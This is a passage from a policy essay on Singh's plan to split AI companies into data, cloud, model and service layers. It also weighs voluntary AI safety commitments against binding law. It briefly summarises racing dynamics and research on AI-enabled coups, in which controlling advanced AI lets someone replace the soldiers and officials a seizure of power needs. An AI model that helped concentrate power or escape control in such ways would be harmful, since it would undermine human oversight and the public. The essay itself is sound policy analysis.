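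Separating the layers does not prevent a monopoly within one of them, and Singh concedes that an AI supplier might become too powerful even if it never dealt with the public. In that case, he would put the supplier under the joint ownership of its customers, as with the hospitals, or turn it into something like a public utility. He took the utility idea partly from OpenAI, whose chief executive had compared its aims to those of a utility. Singh praised OpenAI for asking who would benefit from AI but objected that it made its decisions in secret. He also disliked Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI, part of which came as use of Microsoft's cloud, because close partnerships can join layers as effectively as ownership does.

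The hospital model suits AI that does one job in one sector. In 2020 Singh doubted that a single, all-purpose AI was technically or socially feasible. But the leading models of 2026 are general-purpose, and each company sells the same model to hospitals, banks and programmers. A group of hospitals could adapt an open-weight model using their own records, and perhaps own the result, but they could not afford to train a frontier model. His public-utility option seems more realistic than the trust for frontier models.

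### An illustration: Google in four parts

The table illustrates the full version of Singh's scheme by applying it to Google's present businesses. Singh himself did not draw up a plan for dividing the company.

| Layer | Google's businesses | What would end | What would replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Records from Search, Maps, Android, YouTube and Fitbit | Google's exclusive use of the records | Independent managers give Google's former businesses and their rivals access on the same terms |
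| Cloud | Google Cloud, including its data centres and chips | Preferential treatment for Google's own AI | The developer of Gemini rents computing on terms also open to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Intelligence | The Gemini models and AI for predicting traffic | The developer's ownership of consumer services | The developer sells its models to any service company without discrimination |
| Services | Search, YouTube, the Maps and Gemini apps, and Google's sister company Waymo | Privileged access to Google's data, cloud and models | Each service buys what it needs from any supplier |

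The largest effect might be financial. Google's advertising income helps pay for its data centres and for training Gemini. After a split, the Gemini company would have to cover its costs from customers and investors, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. That would remove an advantage Google has over newcomers, but could also reduce spending on research.

The boundary between the last two layers is the hardest to draw. The Gemini app is little more than an interface to a Gemini model. If a developer may not deal directly with consumers, Google would have to give up the app, and OpenAI would have to give up ChatGPT. Singh's rule would then restrict the newcomers as much as the old monopolies. Developers would also lose the conversations they use to improve their models. In a footnote, Singh acknowledges that AI suppliers would lose this kind of access and says shared data could make up for some of it.

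A split would still require supervision. Someone would have to check that the cloud company charged everyone the same price and that the data managers gave equal access. These rules on conduct have the enforcement problems Singh describes, but separation should make them easier to enforce, since a cloud company that owns no AI has less reason to favour one developer over another.

### What the split would cost

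An integrated company can design its chips, data centres and models to work together, and avoids paying a supplier's profit at each stage. Separation might therefore make AI more expensive or slower to improve. Singh accepts that this "may even be true to some extent", but replies that the gains from integration may be short-lived, because a dominant company without competition has less reason to innovate. He also thinks digital intelligence makes an economy so much more efficient that society can give up part of the gain, and he treats how much to give up as a political decision.

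Singh does not estimate how much intelligence would be wasted by spreading it among many owners. His own theory suggests that it could be a lot, because he claims that intelligence works best with one "brain" and one combined dataset. If he is wrong about that, less would be wasted, but the danger he wants to prevent would also be smaller.

Anthropic reached the top of the model rankings while renting computing from other companies, which is some evidence that developing AI models can be separated from owning a cloud. There is less evidence about separating models from consumer services, since the leading developers all sell both.

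### A new law and a new regulator

Singh calls complete separation a "regulatory ideal-type", meaning a model to work from and adapt. Regulators could separate only some layers, or separate them only in part, depending on the sector and the size of the company. They would also keep using rules on conduct. When he announced the paper on a mailing list, Singh called the approach "somewhat radical" but said it built on policies that governments were already trying.

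He doubts that existing laws would allow much of this. For example, no law said who held the economic rights to data, so it was unclear whether a regulator could force companies to share it. He proposes a framework law, which sets out general principles and leaves the details to later rules. The new regulator would be independent and would combine the expertise of competition authorities and technology regulators. In his view, competition authorities can punish companies but know little about data, while technology regulators understand open standards but usually rely on voluntary cooperation.

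Governments have since moved some way towards Singh's position. The European Union's Digital Markets Act and a similar British law let regulators set rules for the largest platforms in advance, according to *How to build a sovereign AI stack*, an article by a former chair of the Indian parliament's finance committee. Both laws include rules on making services work together and on companies favouring their own products. Singh wanted regulators to act early in this way, but the laws rely mostly on conduct rules, which he considered too weak. India drafted a Digital Competition Bill in 2024 and later withdrew it. Business Today's *CCI may consider market study on digital economy* (2026) reported that in July 2026 India's competition commission was still considering whether to study the digital economy.

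### Can a country split a foreign company?

India cannot order Google to sell its American data centres. Singh does not address this problem directly, but he suggests data localisation, which requires a country's data to be stored and processed within its borders. He counts this as a form of structural separation because it puts the data within reach of local courts, even if a foreign company still controls it. India's e-commerce rule also shows that a government can restrict what a foreign company does in its market without changing how the company operates elsewhere.

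Localisation would have little effect on a model that an American company had trained at home on public text. India could still require cloud companies operating there to offer rival models on equal terms, or refuse to buy public services that tied a model to one cloud. These measures depend on the size of the Indian market, and a company might simply leave a smaller country. Singh calls for international action alongside national laws, but he does not explain how smaller countries would combine their bargaining power.

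Building replacements at home is expensive too. *Not The AI Sovereignty We Want, But The One We Can Get* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research centre, puts the budget of the government's IndiaAI Mission at about $1.2 billion over five years. Alphabet's capital spending in 2025 alone was $91 billion, about 76 times as much. The institution therefore recommends open-source models and wider use of AI over trying to build everything domestically. Countries with less money could adopt someone else's public systems. Gateway House reports that India is offering its own, along with low-cost AI models, to more than 45 countries. Those that accept would depend on India for part of their technology, although open systems should be easier to leave.

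### Power for the state

Taking data away from companies means giving somebody else authority over it. In the June paper, Singh leaves open whether private, community or public bodies should manage personal data. In *Data as public good, and the public sector*, an extract from his January 2020 study, he expects the public sector to run most of the shared data infrastructures. He worries mainly there that government will be too weak to do its job. For example, a city that wanted to manage traffic might have to beg Google for travel data, buy it, or hand the whole service over to Google.

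The same data could help a government watch its citizens. According to PRS Legislative Research, the first report of the committee on which Singh sat allowed requests for data for a "sovereign purpose", such as national security, and gave the health ministry as an example of a trustee for citizens' health data. Bailey, Parsheera and Sane (2021), in *Comments on the Report by the Committee of Experts*, warned that the plan could increase state surveillance and called for a more decentralised system. According to PRS Legislative Research, the committee's revised report of December 2020 put more emphasis on sharing data for research, policy and public services, and let communities form organisations to complain to the regulator about harm.

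Jai Vipra, Singh's former co-author, later argued in *What Would a People-centred AI Policy for India Look Like?* (2024) that digital sovereignty should not mean a government's freedom "to impose its wishes on its own people". A country could end its dependence on Google without giving its citizens more freedom. Vipra's example is Agri Stack, a government project to bring farming data and services together. Farmers' groups opposed it, and Vipra objects that it relies on flawed land records and could open Indian agriculture to large companies.

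Vipra's article also praises India's instant payments system, UPI, for preventing any company from monopolising digital payments, and calls for more public control over such systems, so Vipra is not arguing for leaving data with Big Tech. Vipra adds to Singh's case a test of whether public control serves the public, which a government can fail even when it has beaten a foreign monopoly.

Singh gives no real answer to the surveillance objection in his June paper. He comes closest in a footnote, where he says decentralised social media could escape both state control and private censorship. Singh and Gurumurthy propose more protection, because their National Data Trust would be independent and could rule on disputes. But they also suggest that the "closest governmental unit" might act as a community's trustee, and their outline of the law sets no specific limits on police or intelligence agencies.

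Under Singh's rule, a business that uses shared data may not manage the pool. Extending the rule to government departments would be one safeguard, because a health ministry could then ask for hospital data but could not decide whether to release it.

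## What does his critique imply about voluntary safety commitments and existential risk?

Singh's critique implies that promises from AI companies cannot replace law. It implies much less about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. No known article, talk or mailing-list post by Singh discusses extinction or the voluntary safety commitments of frontier AI companies, which are promises about testing, security or restraint that no law compels the companies to keep. Any account of what he would think of these commitments is therefore an inference, mainly from his June 2020 paper.

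### Self-regulation in the 2020 paper

Singh did write about self-regulation by online marketplaces. A study of e-commerce published by the Competition Commission of India in January 2020 found that platforms had far more information and bargaining power than the businesses selling through them. The commission advised platforms to regulate themselves in five areas and gave guidelines for each, but made no binding rules. Singh read the guidelines as a preview of remedies the commission might impose later, and thought some could become formal rules for larger platforms. He therefore saw some use in voluntary measures as early versions of compulsory ones. He also quoted Kristalina Georgieva of the International Monetary Fund, who said there was "no substitute for high-quality regulation and supervision".

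His doubts about enforcing binding rules on conduct apply even more to voluntary commitments, which a company can usually drop without breaking any law. But this inference is weaker for AI safety than for market power. A marketplace gives up profit by treating its sellers fairly, so it has a reason to cheat, whereas an AI company that lost control of a model, or let thieves copy it, would be among the victims. Companies should therefore do some safety work out of self-interest, even without a law, but probably not enough, because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

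In a footnote, Singh complained that AI was central to most discussion of digital society, yet there was "almost no economic conception or approach around it". The same complaint applies to most safety commitments, which cover how a company tests and guards a model but not who owns it or profits from it. A company could keep all its safety promises and still gain the kind of control over hospitals or banks that worries Singh.

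### IT for Change's position

Singh's former organisation, IT for Change, has made that argument about AI governance since ChatGPT appeared. Its list of its own work, *Assessing the AI Moment from a Global South Perspective*, includes a roundtable it held in Amsterdam in June 2023 on the political economy of AI. WACC's *Reframing AI governance through a political economy lens*, an article with almost the same title as the roundtable, describes laws against the risks of AI as vital but "not enough" without a radical change in who controls knowledge and innovation. In 2024 IT for Change asked the G20 countries to agree on guidelines for governing computing power, which it said Big Tech largely controlled.

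Its fullest recent statement is IT for Change's *AI Governance from the South*, a February 2026 brief. The organisation argues that governments concentrate on "downstream risks and harmful use-cases" and do not address the conditions under which companies produce AI. It proposes "baselines", conditions that all AI development should meet, and "redlines", the points at which a company or government has breached them. Safety campaigners usually use "red lines" to mean something else, such as abilities that no AI system should have.

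These positions agree with Singh's on the main point, that rules should cover the resources behind AI as well as its uses, but they are not evidence of what he thinks about safety. The same caution applies to LobbyControl's *Beyond Big Tech* (2024), a white paper that says leaving markets to regulate themselves has failed. It thanks Singh for his contribution, but other people drafted it.

### Have companies kept their promises?

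At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for measuring severe risks, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to deploy models that crossed them. Bot Populi's *AI regulation talk*, a 2026 essay, calls these "empty promises that did not see the light of day". That is wrong about publication, since Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all published frameworks. Anthropic's first version, which predated the summit, included a plan to test for dangerous capabilities at least once for every 400% increase in the computing power its models used, according to an article from the think tank OMFIF (2023). But each company writes its own thresholds and largely decides for itself whether a model has crossed them.

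The evidence is better for an earlier set of promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored sixteen companies on eight commitments from 2023, using only what the companies had made public. The first seven companies to sign, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, averaged 69%, while the eight that joined two months later averaged about 45%. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the trained parameters a thief would need to copy a model. The average there was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

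The study shows that outsiders often could not tell whether the companies had kept their promises, which is much the same as Singh's complaint about the lack of data audits. It does not show how many promises the companies broke, because even a company with excellent security would score zero if it published nothing about it.

Some companies also worked against binding rules while making voluntary promises. In 2023, the year it signed the White House commitments, OpenAI lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Lobbying on AI safety regulations* (2025). OpenAI argued that models like GPT-4 should not face strict obligations unless someone adapted them for specific uses, and it pushed to delay transparency requirements and limit liability. This lobbying makes it hard to treat the promises as a sign that companies would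 welcome supervision, though a company can sincerely object to one law and still mean its promises.

The newest promises include outside audits. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026) explains in *What's In A Name? Executive Order Directs Agencies To Say 'Super Intelligence'...*. Reuters (December 2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

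Outside auditors would partly answer Singh's objection, because someone other than the company would see the evidence. How much they can do will depend on what the companies let them inspect and whether they may publish their findings. The timing is also awkward, since the companies are to choose their auditors before the standards are due. An auditor may be reluctant to fail a client that pays its fees and can end its contract, a problem long familiar in finance.

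Anthropic went further than the accord required. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (making a model act as its developers intend). He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

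Anthropic's training delay is a real commercial sacrifice, and it counts against the view that companies never restrain themselves. But it will probably do little to delay dangerous capabilities worldwide. The AI Futures Project (December 2026), in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, modelled the delay as postponing them by a median of two to three days. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research in the meantime, and its decision did not bind OpenAI or Google. The forecast covers only timing, so the delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to make its models harder to steal. However, a company acting alone cannot slow its rivals, while a law could apply to all of them at once.

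### Can promises lead to law?

Defenders of voluntary commitments can argue that these commitments help prepare for legislation. Lawmakers rarely know how to test a frontier model or what counts as a serious incident. If companies try out procedures first, regulators can later copy, correct and require them. Singh read the Indian guidelines of 2020 in roughly this way.

Developers can choose to sign the EU's Code of Practice, as OpenAI did, and follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the code is formally voluntary but the duties behind it are mandatory, so a company that refuses to sign still has to obey the Act.

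Outside Europe, there is often no such law to back the promises. Bot Populi's *Pragmatic deal or tragic compromise* criticises a UN policy brief that admitted self-regulation by platforms was not enough and then relied on platforms to reform themselves. The international AI summits have also come to rely on voluntary action by industry. Bot Populi's 2026 essay reports that the first summit, at Bletchley in England in 2023, discussed a principle that developers should prove a model safe before deploying it. The declaration from the Delhi summit in February 2026, endorsed by more than 90 countries, relied on "industry-led voluntary measures". The Centre for Communication Governance's *Multistakeholder promises and power gaps in global AI summits* complains that nobody set up a way to track whether such commitments are carried out.

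For the countries Singh writes about, binding rules may also bring retaliation. According to Bot Populi's essay, the US government threatened India with 50% tariffs in 2025 and pressed it to give up the right to tax digital services, regulate cross-border data flows and require local data storage. Local storage requirements are one of the few tools Singh offers a country that cannot break up a foreign company. If the US can make a country give them up in a trade deal, a national law of the kind he proposes is less secure than his paper suggests.

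The essay therefore calls for a binding global agreement, with heavier duties for the more powerful countries and companies. The UN held the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) describes it as a forum for deliberation, which falls short of a treaty. According to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), the United States opposes formal global structures for governing AI but may accept voluntary cooperation.

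### Does talk of extinction distract from economic power?

In May 2023, hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* traces the worry back to at least 2014. Critics of Big Tech objected that attention was going to a hypothetical future while a few companies already held too much power.

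Some critics think the focus on existential risk suits AI companies. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, published by the German organisation AlgorithmWatch, contrasts AI executives with the tobacco companies of the 1950s, which delayed regulation by asking for more research. In *What normal Americans, not AI companies, want for AI*, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute observed that OpenAI tended to ask for regulation of "artificial general intelligence" or of models above some threshold, which left out everything it was already selling. AlgorithmWatch has also published a milder criticism, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, in which Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but think that extreme claims about superintelligence weaken governance.

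Singh's footnote about the missing economics of AI suggests he is nearer to this side, though he doesn't discuss companies' motives there. Those motives wouldn't show whether the danger is real, because a company may find it convenient to talk about a real danger.

The claim that concern about extinction crowds out economic questions is easier to check. Brookings reports that by the Delhi summit, the agenda had shifted from safety towards adoption and development. If fear of extinction had been holding back action on Big Tech's power, the summit should have produced some. Instead, the United States promoted American chips, clouds and models as the way for other countries to gain "sovereign" AI, and the declaration included a request for voluntary measures from companies. One summit is limited evidence, but it suggests that American policy and the companies' own influence were bigger obstacles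 than the attention given to extinction.

People who worry most about extinction can answer that changing an AI model's owner does not make it safe. If a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, it can do so whether it belongs to Google, a hospital trust or a ministry. More owners may also mean more developers to supervise, and more pressure on each to hurry. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) studied that pressure in *Racing to the Precipice*, a mathematical model of teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Precautions slow a team down, so each team is tempted to cut them. In their model, adding teams can raise the chance of disaster, especially when risk-taking affects who wins more than skill does. This result depends on the assumption that the first team to finish gains an enormous advantage.

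Parts of Singh's scheme are open to this objection. He wants many organisations to hold pieces of a society's intelligence, which would be fairly harmless for a model that reads hospital scans but riskier for one that can find weaknesses in other people's software. Under his plan, a neutral cloud company would not look at its customers' data, but a safety regulator might want it to report anyone training a dangerous model. A law could perhaps reconcile the two by requiring cloud companies to report how much computing each customer uses without reading their data. Open-weight models are a harder case. A central bank can download one to avoid depending on a foreign supplier, but nobody can recall the downloaded copy if the model turns out to be dangerous.

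His public-utility option is better on safety, because a single regulated developer would have no rival to race and would be easier to inspect than twenty. But it would also concentrate a great deal of power in the utility and the government behind it, and Singh gives little detail on how to restrain either. Splitting up the largest companies could still help with safety, because a company that supplies a government's cloud, software and AI is well placed to resist that government's inspectors. Separating those businesses would weaken its position.

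### Where the two camps agree

Many people who fear catastrophe from AI distrust voluntary commitments as much as Singh's allies do. The OMFIF article that described Anthropic's framework warned against overestimating it, and argued that governments should manage catastrophic risks, "not big tech companies". The Future of Life Institute, which compiled the record of lobbying, also organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. Connor Leahy, an AI researcher who campaigns on extinction risk, told Canadian MPs that the promises once made for unregulated social media "have turned out to be lies", according to the parliamentary record at openparliament.ca.

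Some American politicians have combined opposition to Big Tech's power with concern about existential risk. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on advanced models until a federal regulator set safety rules. TheWrap quotes a statement about the bill that blames "Big Tech companies" for losing control of their own technology. Singh also wanted a new regulator, but one that would address market power, and he never proposed stopping development.

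Both camps also worry about concentrated control. In November 2026 the UN's human rights chief warned that a few "tech barons" held power over AI in an almost mediaeval way, according to Digital Journal's *AI being run in a 'mediaeval' way* (2026). Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe an extreme version in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Anyone seizing a country today needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who can refuse, but someone who controlled sufficiently advanced AI might be able to replace them.

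Singh wrote in 2020 that digital concentration creates a basis for "all-round economic, social, political and cultural power". If that power became total and the lock-in he expected made it permanent, it would be an existential risk even if nobody died. The cases he cites are far less extreme. Uber's drivers and India's shopkeepers may lose income and independence to a dominant company, but their governments can still change the law.

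The two camps have even arrived at the same proposal, a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory that many countries jointly fund. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute argued for one run by middle powers at a briefing during the Delhi summit, as the journalist Punam Singh (2026) reported in *Why India may need a middle-power AI alliance to secure digital sovereignty*. The Global Digital Justice Forum, to which IT for Change belongs, wants a global public facility that would give researchers and innovators in developing countries access to computing power, according to the civil society project CADE. The two camps could still disagree over who gets to use it, because the forum wants to widen access, while a laboratory that built a dangerous model would have to restrict access.
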